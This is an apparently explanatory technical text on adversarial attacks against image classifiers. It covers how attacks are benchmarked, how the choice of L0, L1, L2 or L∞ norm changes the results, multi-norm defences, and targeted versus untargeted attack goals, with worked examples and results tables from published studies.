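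Even when attacks are tested on the same networks, comparing distances across datasets can be misleading. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 410 pixels on ImageNet and 16 on MNIST, but that was about 0.5% of the ImageNet image and 2% of the MNIST image. They also describe it as the first published attack to cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet. This can be true only among L0 attacks, since Szegedy and colleagues had already made AlexNet label ImageNet pictures as ostriches.

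Carlini and Wagner's comparison didn't treat the attacks equally in every respect. They wrote their own versions of DeepFool, FGSM and the basic iterative method, took JSMA from the CleverHans library, and left out L-BFGS. They set no common limit on computation. They declined to publish exact running times because they had written only some of the attacks to process hundreds of images at once, and they considered an unfair comparison worse than none.

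### AttackBench and the best known distance

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to test attacks under the same conditions. They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from popular libraries and, where available, from the original authors. Each implementation runs on the same networks and images, and its computation is limited to the same maximum number of queries, each a single forward or backward pass through the network.

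Limiting iterations would not be enough. Many attacks use two queries per iteration, and some use far more because they restart or tune their own settings. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives, the search for c took about 400,000 queries for one image.

AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts queries and stops the attack at the limit. It also keeps the best adversarial example found during the run. Many implementations return only the last image, which may be worse than an earlier one. The attack's own code needs no changes.

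The score compares each attack with the best result that any of them achieved:

1. For each image, take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found.
2. Draw a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget for these best distances, and another for the attack being scored.
3. Measure the area under each curve, up to the budget ε₀ at which the best distances bring robust accuracy to zero.
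4. Compute the score from the two areas:

score = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best distances)

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images. The printed equation uses the robust accuracy at ε₀ instead, but the accompanying text makes clear that clean accuracy is meant. A perfect score is 1, or 100 on the scale of the results quoted earlier, and 0 means that the attack found no adversarial examples within ε₀.

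The five images from the beginning show what this adds to the older measures. Suppose their distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09 are the best known, and another attack does slightly worse on three of the images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 60% |
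| Other attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 60% |

The median and the robust accuracy at 0.03 are identical, so the attacks would look equal in a paper that reported either one. With ε₀ = 0.09 and every image classified correctly at the start, each area is the average distance, with anything above 0.09 counted as 0.09. The areas are 0.042 and 0.050, so the second attack scores (0.09 − 0.050)/(0.09 − 0.042) = 0.040/0.048, or about 0.83. It would get the same score if it had failed completely on the fifth image, because everything beyond ε₀ counts the same.

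Cinà and colleagues rank attacks separately for each norm. They average each attack's scores over several networks so that an attack tuned to one of them doesn't top the ranking. Adding a new attack doesn't require running the old ones again. If the new attack finds closer adversarial examples, the best distances shrink and the older attacks' scores are likely to fall.

The best known distance can be larger than the smallest possible one. If a defence misled every gradient-based attack in the collection, all of them could overestimate the distance, and the best of them would still score close to 1. The collection is still much larger than the handful of attacks compared in a typical paper, and its results show that no single attack is enough, since even the top scorers on CIFAR-10 missed closer adversarial examples that some other attack found.

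The benchmark includes 102 implementations of 20 attacks, an average of about five per attack, and versions with the same name could give significantly different results. Cinà and colleagues found programming errors, some of which kept attacks from finishing. A poor result for a named attack may therefore reflect a particular library more than the method, which is one reason to treat the 2016 DeepFool figures with caution.

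### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AttackBench uses a fixed set of networks to compare attacks. To compare defences, researchers need a fixed attack that works without tuning, and Croce and Hein published AutoAttack for this purpose in 2020. It runs four attacks within a set budget and counts an image as robust only if the image withstands all of them:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts automatically.
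- **APGD-T** uses the same optimiser with a different loss and aims at several target classes in turn.
- **FAB-T** is the version of FAB that heads for one likely class at a time.
- **Square Attack** uses only the model's scores, so it can still work when a defence has made the gradients useless.

The loss in APGD-T is a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Cinà and colleagues name DLR, cross-entropy and the plain logit margin as the losses that most attacks now use. The untargeted form is

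DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the familiar logit margin. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, which had caused so much trouble with defensive distillation.

On the grey four-pixel image, the logits are 0, −1.2 and −1.6, so the DLR loss is −1.2/1.6 = −0.75. Multiplying every logit by 100, as distillation roughly does, gives −120/160, which is still −0.75. The loss is zero at a decision boundary and positive once the label is wrong. It needs at least three classes, and the targeted form needs four because its denominator also includes the fourth-largest logit.

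RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models mainly by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, its standard budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. The ranking makes defences easier to compare, but each figure applies to one norm and one budget, and two models could swap ranks under a different norm or budget. Each figure is also only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

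### Tasks other than image classification

Attacks are harder to compare when the model does something other than assign one label to an image. Of the five attacks, FGSM has been used on the widest range of models, probably because it needs only a loss and one gradient. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes experiments in which it worked against recurrent networks, which process sequences, and against game-playing and control policies trained by reinforcement learning.

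Tasks other than image classification need a different definition of a successful attack. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attacker might want to replace the whole output or change only part of it, such as by removing the pedestrians from a street scene. In experiments with FGSM on segmentation, many observations from image classification did not carry over. An image-retrieval system returns a ranked list instead of a label, and Huang and colleagues describe an attack that succeeds by moving irrelevant pictures to the top.

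Sometimes the natural measure of failure has no useful gradient. Speech-recognition researchers count wrong words, and that count changes in jumps, as an image classifier's label does. The Houdini attack therefore uses a substitute loss designed to follow the task's own error measure. In one early study, autoencoders appeared much harder to attack than classifiers, but the two have no common distance for comparison because an attack on an autoencoder aims for a different reconstruction rather than a different label.

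## How the choice of norm changes the result

On the grey four-pixel image, the nearest wrong class depends on the norm. The table gives the smallest change that ties each class with A. Under L0, this is the number of pixels that have to change. The table also includes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which many later tests use but none of the five founding attacks does.

| Target | L2 | L∞ | L0 | L1 |
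|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 pixel | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 pixels | 0.80 |

An attacker who accepts any error changes the label to B under L2, L0 and L1, but to C under L∞. The norm also affects whether the classifier counts as robust. With a budget of 0.25, no attack can change the label under L2, but an attack can change it to C under L∞.

### How each norm spends its budget

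When the perturbation is small, each pixel adds approximately its change times its gradient entry to a class's margin. The norm defines how the size of the whole perturbation is measured, so it also determines which pixel changes raise the margin most for a given size.

L∞ limits the change to each pixel separately, so the best attack moves every pixel by the full ε, even those that barely matter. L2 limits the sum of the squared changes. Doubling the change to a pixel quadruples its contribution to that sum, so the best attack spreads the change across pixels in proportion to the gradient. L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry until that pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value. L0 limits only the number of pixels changed, which favours large changes to a few pixels.

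The two margin gradients, (4, 0, 0, 0) for B and (2, 2, 2, 2) for C, have the same L2 length. An L2 budget therefore raises both margins equally fast, and the attack reaches B first because B starts closer. Under L∞, every pixel can change by the full budget. Changing any of the four pixels raises C's margin, but only the first affects B's, so C's margin rises twice as fast (the dual-norm formula used for DeepFool gives the same answer). Under L0, as in the JSMA example, setting one pixel to its maximum is enough to reach B, while reaching C takes two.

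The choice of norm also affects how an attack searches. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that the steepest L1 step changes a single input value, which makes PGD very slow in that norm. Their attack, SLIDE, changes the input values with the largest gradient entries at once.

L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes, but they often don't need to. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped how far any single colour value could move and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of an attack's success. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, this cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack's success rate fell only from 89.0% to 85.0% when no value could move by more than 4/255. The cap has to apply during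 the attack's search, because trimming finished perturbations sometimes destroyed most of their effect. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks.

The four-pixel classifier shows why the answer varies. An attacker can put C's L1 budget of 0.8 on two of the last three pixels or spread it over all four, but has to put B's budget on pixel 1.

Li, Wang and Wu (2020) found in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* that images from L2 attacks had unusually large input gradients, which made them easy to detect, while images from L∞ attacks did not have such large gradients. But the norm may not be the cause. Their L2 attacks were DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DDN, which all stop close to the decision boundary, where the loss is steep. The L∞ attacks FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget and often go well past the boundary.

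### Converting one norm into another

For a perturbation with n values, these inequalities link the norms:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖_2

‖δ‖_2 ≤ √‖δ‖_0 · ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖_∞

Multiplying a root mean square change by √n, where n is the number of input values, gives its exact L2 length. An L∞ budget of ε gives only a maximum L2 length, which the attack reaches if it moves every value by the full ε.

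| Published figure | Values per image | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS on MNIST, 0.058 per pixel | 784 | 1.62 |
| FGSM on MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 784 | up to 7.0 |
| L-BFGS on AlexNet, 0.0065 per pixel | 196,608 (at 256 × 256) | 2.89 |
| Standard L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 3,072 | up to 1.74 |

The AlexNet perturbation is about nine times smaller per pixel than the MNIST one, but its L2 norm is larger because the image has 250 times as many values.

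The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and each permits perturbations that the other two forbid. Moving every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 norm about 3.5 times the L2 budget and an L1 norm of about 96. The L2 budget lets a single value move by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ limit. The L1 budget is enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

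The inequalities also don't show how much damage a budget can do. On MNIST, every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.07 has an L2 length of at most 1.96. When Croce and Hein tested FAB on an ordinary MNIST network, the strongest L∞ attack at 0.07 left accuracy at 40.4%. With an L2 budget of 2, accuracy fell to 0.2%. The maximum L2 length is almost the same in both cases, but the L2 attacker can concentrate the change on the pixels that matter.

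L0 figures on colour images also need converting, since some papers count pixels and others count each colour channel separately. Changing k pixels alters between k and 3k channel values. Carlini and Wagner's average of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 13 to 39 values, and the 46 values that Combey and colleagues report for JSMA correspond to at least 16 pixels.

The best attack also depends on whether the limit is on pixels or channels. If it is on pixels, changing all three colour values in a pixel counts the same as changing one. With a limit on channels, each changed value counts, so the attacker may do better to change one colour in each of many pixels. Carlini and Wagner don't consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour in a pixel but not another, though they count by channel when comparing their attack with others that allow this. Kotyan and Vargas count by pixel.

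### Robustness under one norm and another

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the norm. Kotyan and Vargas attacked a ResNet and a capsule network, which groups its units, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. When their attack could change ten pixels by any amount, it fooled the ResNet on 85% of images and the capsule network on 41%. When it could change every value by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale, the figures were 83% and 97%. At limits of three and five, the capsule network did better under both norms, so the ranking also depended on how much change was allowed.

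Adversarial training makes the differences much larger. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network, a PreAct ResNet-18, against one norm at a time and then attacked each resulting model in all three norms. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks. MAX trains on the most damaging of the three attacks for each image, and E-AT trains on either L1 or L∞ attacks in each batch.

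| Training | Clean images | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (0.5) | L1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training against L∞ attacks also protects a model fairly well against L2 attacks, but hardly at all against L1 attacks. On ImageNet, an L∞-trained ResNet-50 kept 29.8% accuracy under L∞ attacks at its training budget of 4/255, and 0% under L1 attacks at a budget of 255.

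E-AT never trains on L2 attacks, yet it resists them about as well as MAX. A flat boundary explains why. The L2 distance to it is at least the geometric mean of the L1 and L∞ distances:

d_2 ≥ √(d_1 · d_∞)

On the four-pixel classifier the two sides are equal, with √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30 for B and √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40 for C. With the CIFAR-10 budgets, a linear classifier that resists both the L1 and the L∞ attacks must also resist L2 changes of about 0.61, more than the 0.5 used in the test. Croce and Hein calculate the exact figure as 0.618. For a boundary of any shape, the guaranteed L2 resistance is only about 0.22, so the argument depends on the network being roughly linear near each image. When Croce and Hein varied the L1 and L∞ budgets but kept their geometric mean fixed, L2 robustness stayed about the same, as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

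### Why the norms conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. Their example has two classes, one strong feature and a set of weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. Each weak feature is very noisy, and its average leans slightly towards the correct class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with averages of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages ±300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An L1 attacker needs a budget of about 300 to reverse a typical sum, while an L∞ attacker can reverse it by shifting each feature by 0.06. A classifier that uses the strong feature instead has the opposite weakness. It withstands any L∞ change below 1 but fails if an L1 attacker changes that feature by slightly more than 1.

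Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help. When the L∞ budget is twice the weak features' average and the L1 budget is 2, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh caution that results for such simple problems don't prove the same is true for real images.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. With budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1, networks trained against a single norm reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy, respectively, against attacks in that norm. One network could exceed 66.2% against both attacks only by beating the network trained against L1 alone. MAX training reached 61.1% against both, about five points below that mark.

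Results on MNIST were worse. A network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks seemed robust to all three, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The cause was a form of gradient masking. L∞ training at ε = 0.3 makes the first layer ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the most an L∞ attacker can add to a black pixel. An L2 attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.8, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD doesn't find the larger change that would work. Testing with PGD alone, even in every norm, would have missed this failure.

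*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced a classifier that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best explains the input. The paper reported state-of-the-art robustness in L0, L2 and L∞, but according to Tramèr and Boneh, each version of the classifier strongly resisted either L2 or L∞ attacks, but not both.

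### Recent defences against several norms

Training against attacks in one norm still leaves a network vulnerable to attacks in another. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms for updating a network's weights. On a PreAct ResNet-18, L∞ training with the usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, gave 8.1% accuracy under L1 attacks. Training on both L∞ and L1 attacks gave a union accuracy of 40.4% with stochastic gradient descent, 39.3% with Muon, a newer algorithm, and 36.5% with AdamW. The choice of training attacks therefore affected robustness far more than the choice of algorithm.

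Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce the conflict directly with a method called *RAMP*. It makes an L∞ and an L1 adversarial version of each training image. When the network still classifies the L∞ version correctly, RAMP pushes its output for the L1 version towards the same answer. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy, within normal variation of MAX's 44.0%. The gains were larger when training started from large networks that already resisted L∞ attacks. RAMP then reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10, against E-AT's 51.6%, and 29.1% on ImageNet, against 23.4%.

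Later gains have been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network with several specialised parts and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its union accuracy was 18.2%, against 15.9% for the best earlier method in its comparison. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 39.7% against 37.5%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP's training and reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets.

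Union accuracy depends heavily on those budgets. Jiang and Singh trained and tested E-AT at two settings, each of which changes the standard budget for one norm. With the L∞ budget cut to 2/255, L1 was the hardest norm and union accuracy was 55.4%. With the L2 budget raised to 1.5, L2 was the hardest and union accuracy was 25.5%. E-AT does badly in the second case because the geometric mean no longer covers the L2 budget.

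An attacker can also mix norms in one perturbation. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between L∞ and L1 changes, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that mixing does not help the attacker against a linear classifier, which fits the small drop.

### Do the norms measure what people see?

Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by the precision of image files, and Papernot and colleagues justified L0 by pointing to inputs that an attacker can't alter freely. The argument for L2 is that it can stay small even when many pixels change slightly.

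Kotyan and Vargas argue for testing with L0 and L∞ and against relying on L1 or L2, which limit the total change but not where it goes. They show an unrecognisable picture with an L2 change of only 356 on the 0–255 scale, and compare this with turning one pixel from black to white, which they put at 765. That figure is the L1 size of the single-pixel change. Its L2 size is about 442, which is still more than 356. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives an L2 change of 443 and leaves the picture easy to recognise, so the recognisable picture has a larger L2 change than the unrecognisable one.

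But L0 and L∞ don't guarantee that the picture keeps its meaning either. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to change which digit an image shows while staying within the usual budgets. A program took an MNIST image, found the closest training image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. The researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

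| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average. JSMA changed about 32 pixels in its original tests, and people could usually still read the digit. The number of changed pixels therefore doesn't show whether a 3 is covered in specks or has become a 5.

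This is a problem for defences, because a model that resists every change within the budget will also ignore changes that alter the right answer. One defended network was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people only 12% of the time on the hand-edited images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right answer never changes within the budget. An undefended network agreed with people more often than the defended ones did. Even training at budgets below 0.1 made networks worse at noticing a real change of digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported this weakness in robust MNIST models.

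For photographs, the evidence of harm is weaker at the budgets in common use. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, but that is three times the standard budget. They also show two changes to an ImageNet photograph, each with an L2 length of 19. One replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and the other adds invisible noise. This shows that L2 is a poor measure of meaning, but not that tests at the usual L2 budget of 2 reward the wrong behaviour.

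The usual reply is that a norm is a test condition and doesn't have to model human vision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the norm and the budget in its definition of robustness. It acknowledges that neither L2 nor L∞ models perception perfectly, but both define exactly what the attacker may do. This is a good reason to report robust accuracy at 8/255, but it doesn't justify calling a network "robust" without naming the norm, since the same network may keep 48% accuracy in L∞ and 6% in L1.

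### Rotations and learned distances

Some changes that people hardly notice are large in every Lp norm. Moving a thin vertical white line on a black background one pixel to the right turns one white pixel black and one black pixel white in every row the line crosses, so the L∞ change is the largest possible.

Networks are also vulnerable to shifts and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker shift CIFAR-10 images by up to three pixels and rotate them by up to 30 degrees, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9%. A network trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but it classified only 8.7% of images correctly under both kinds of attack, applied separately. Training on both raised this to 65.7%. Combining a smaller rotation or shift with smaller L∞ noise cut accuracy to 56.0% and was clearly stronger than either attack alone, unlike mixtures of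 L∞ and L1.

Another option is to learn the distance. LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. In Shirian and colleagues' ImageNet tests, images perturbed under some of the caps had lower LPIPS distances from the originals than images perturbed without a cap at the same L1 budget. But the capped attacks may have used less of that budget, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge the images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could classify an image correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

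Training against a learned distance hasn't clearly beaten training against several norms. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight kinds of attack not used in their training, including patches, artificial fog and snow, and elastic distortion. A network trained with LPIPS, a learned distance, classified 8.0% of images correctly under all eight, compared with 15.9% for one trained with E-AT, which covers several norms, and 2.0% for one trained against L∞ attacks. The LPIPS network had a different architecture from the other two, which may account for some of the gap.

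## Naming a target class or accepting any error

On the grey four-pixel image, an attacker who accepts any error ends up at the nearest wrong class, which is B under L2 and C under L∞. An attacker who has named a class in advance must reach that class even if another is nearer. Naming a target therefore never shortens the distance an attack has to cover, and on ImageNet it can make that distance many times longer.

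### How the goal enters the objective

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct class, J(x + δ, y), and a targeted attack lowers the loss of the chosen class, J(x + δ, t). With two classes, the attacks are equivalent because any probability the correct class loses goes to the target. With more classes, that probability can go to any of the other classes. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, consider untargeted attacks more feasible because they only have to lower the confidence of the correct prediction. They add that a targeted attack's perturbation grows as the network's confidence in the target falls.

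Written as logit margins, the two goals are:

untargeted: maximise (largest Z_i with i ≠ y) − Z_y

targeted: maximise Z_t − (largest Z_i with i ≠ t)

The first is positive when any wrong class outranks y, and the second only when t outranks every other class. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler targeted form, Z_t − Z_y, which can be positive even when a third class outranks t. Suppose an attacker aiming for C on the grey image raises pixels 1 and 2 to their maximum. C passes A by 0.4, but B passes A by 0.8, so the network labels the image B.

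Attacks that work without gradients switch goals in the same way. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku et al., 2019) gives both forms for two of them, ZOO and Opt-Attack. ZOO needs only the class probabilities and uses margins between their logarithms. These equal the logit margins, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit. Opt-Attack, which needs only the label, measures how far an image must move in a given direction before the label stops being y, or before it becomes t, and then searches for the direction with the shortest distance.

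### Turning one kind of attack into the other

To make FGSM or PGD targeted, an attacker replaces the true label in the loss with the target class t and reverses the sign of the step. To make a targeted attack untargeted, the attacker can either replace the targeted margin with the untargeted one and run a single search, or run the targeted attack on every wrong class. If the attacker tries every class, a minimum-norm attack keeps the result closest to the original input, while an attack with a fixed perturbation budget needs only one success.

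If every search were perfect, the single search and the run through all classes would give the same answer. Real searches get stuck. Take one pixel with a budget of 0.2 and two wrong classes whose margins over the right one are

B: −0.2 + min(δ, 0.1)

C: −0.5 − 3δ

Class B starts with a higher margin than class C, so the untargeted attack follows the slope of B's margin and brightens the pixel. B's margin stops rising at −0.1, so the attack fails. An attack aimed at C darkens the pixel instead. At δ = −0.2, C's margin is +0.1, so the attack succeeds.

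Qin and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet in four ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255, first using the untargeted margin, then targeting each wrong class in turn. LLR, their own method, penalises a loss that bends sharply near the training images, and CURE similarly penalises curvature. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

| Training | Accuracy, one untargeted attack | Accuracy, every class in turn |
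|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| LLR | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 47.69% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training drops from first place to third, although both columns count any error as a success. Qin and colleagues suspect that some gradient masking survives ordinary adversarial training, and a masked gradient can trap a single search. The larger number of searches may also explain some of the drop. Qin and colleagues skipped the test on ImageNet because looping over 1,000 labels could take several days on 50 GPUs.

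### What "less powerful" means

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, referring to what the attacker can achieve. An attacker who can produce any chosen label can cause an error by choosing a wrong one, but an attacker who can only cause errors can't choose the resulting label. However, an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one, because the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of all the targeted ones.

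For their targeted attacks, they define three ways of choosing the target:

- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- **Average case:** draw the target at random, with equal chances, from the wrong classes.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and report the hardest.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. On the four-pixel image, the L2 distances are 0.30 in the best case, 0.35 on average and 0.40 in the worst case. The L∞ distances are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30.

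### From the easiest class to the hardest on ImageNet

With a thousand classes the three cases move much further apart. Adding the hardest target to Carlini and Wagner's Inception v3 results gives these mean distances, with success rates in brackets where they were below 100%:

| Norm | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
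| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| L∞ | Basic iterative method | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

From the easiest target to the hardest, the L2 distance grows about sevenfold, compared with threefold on CIFAR-10 and slightly less than twofold on MNIST. The number of changed pixels (L0) grows by a factor of more than 100, to nearly 6% of the image. Even on a linear model, the pixel count would grow faster than the L2 distance, because an L0 attack changes the most influential pixels first and each additional pixel helps less.

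The outer columns are approximations because they come from 100 random classes per image. Such a sample has only about a one in ten chance of including the easiest class, and the same chance of including the hardest, so the real range is probably wider. The paper also heads the last column "Least Likely", although its text describes the hardest of the sampled classes, which can be a different class. On the four-pixel image, for example, the least likely class is C, with a probability of 0.134, and it is the harder target under L2 but the easier one under L∞.

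Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which goes further than the results in their table. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by about 0.004, which matches the change needed for the easiest target. Random targets needed one and a half times as much on average, and the hardest about two and a half times.

FGSM matches the basic iterative method on the easiest target but does much worse on harder ones, even though the search over ε let it use any step length. It computes only one gradient for each target, at the original image, so it can only try images along a single line. A line that leaves the correct class will usually enter some wrong class eventually, but it may miss the region that the network assigns to one particular class among 999, and a larger ε only moves the image further along the same line. The basic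 iterative method recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can turn towards the target.

FGSM's 100% success rate for the easiest target is also less impressive than it looks. If it comes from the same 100 tries per image and the tries are independent, a 2% chance of success on each try would give at least one success on about 87% of images.

### Aiming at the least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues had picked a deliberately difficult target a little earlier. Their iterative least-likely-class method is the targeted form of the basic iterative method, aimed at y_LL, the class with the lowest probability on the original image:

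x_{k+1} = Clip_{x,ε}(x_k − α·sign(∇J(x_k, y_LL)))

The target stays fixed throughout, and the step size and number of steps are unchanged. In a well-trained network, the least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, so the attack produces errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the targeted least-likely-class method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. It made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε, while the untargeted basic iterative method stopped improving as ε grew. Their follow-up paper reported a misclassification rate of over 99% for the least-likely-class method. Any adversarial image that a targeted attack finds within a perturbation budget would also count as a success for an untargeted attack with the same budget. If the targeted attack causes more errors, as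 in Qin and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the untargeted search must be missing some.

### Which goal a test should use

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) argue that a defence that holds only against targeted attacks is weaker than one that holds against untargeted attacks, even though an attack that can force a chosen class is the stronger attack. Any error within the perturbation budget should lower robust accuracy, and a test that lets the attacker try only one random class will miss most of the possible errors.

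The argument for using targeted attacks on ImageNet is that some of its classes are very similar. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that changing a label from German shepherd to Doberman may not be a meaningful success for an attack. They used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they chose targets at random and reported both how often the attack reached its target and how often the network still classified the image correctly. They also said that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show, a qualification that some later work dropped.

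When any wrong label counts as a success, many successes are confusions between similar classes, such as two dog breeds. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another. They were made from 19,025 images with PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both attacks aimed at a selected class, but the study counted any wrong label on the second network. In 71% of cases, that label was already among the second network's top five guesses for the unaltered image. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were classified as another member of that group. The group has 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a random wrong label would fall in it about 13% of the time. Of the examples made from pictures of birds, which have 59 classes, 71.4% were classified as another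 bird.

These rates come from transferred images and a large PGD budget of 38/255, so they may not hold for a white-box attack at 4/255. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest keeping untargeted attacks but using the ImageNet class hierarchy when counting successes. That would address confusion between dog breeds without making the attack harder.

How much the choice matters is clearest from a defence called feature denoising, which adds blocks to a network that filter its internal signals. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) trained and tested it on ImageNet with random targets. Qin and colleagues attacked the published network both ways, along with networks trained by other methods:

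| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

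Against a network defended by feature denoising, attacks that aim for a particular class fail 62% of the time at a budget of 16/255. Attacks that accept any error leave only 7.5% of images correctly labelled on the same network at the same budget. Reporting only the first figure would make the defence look fairly effective.

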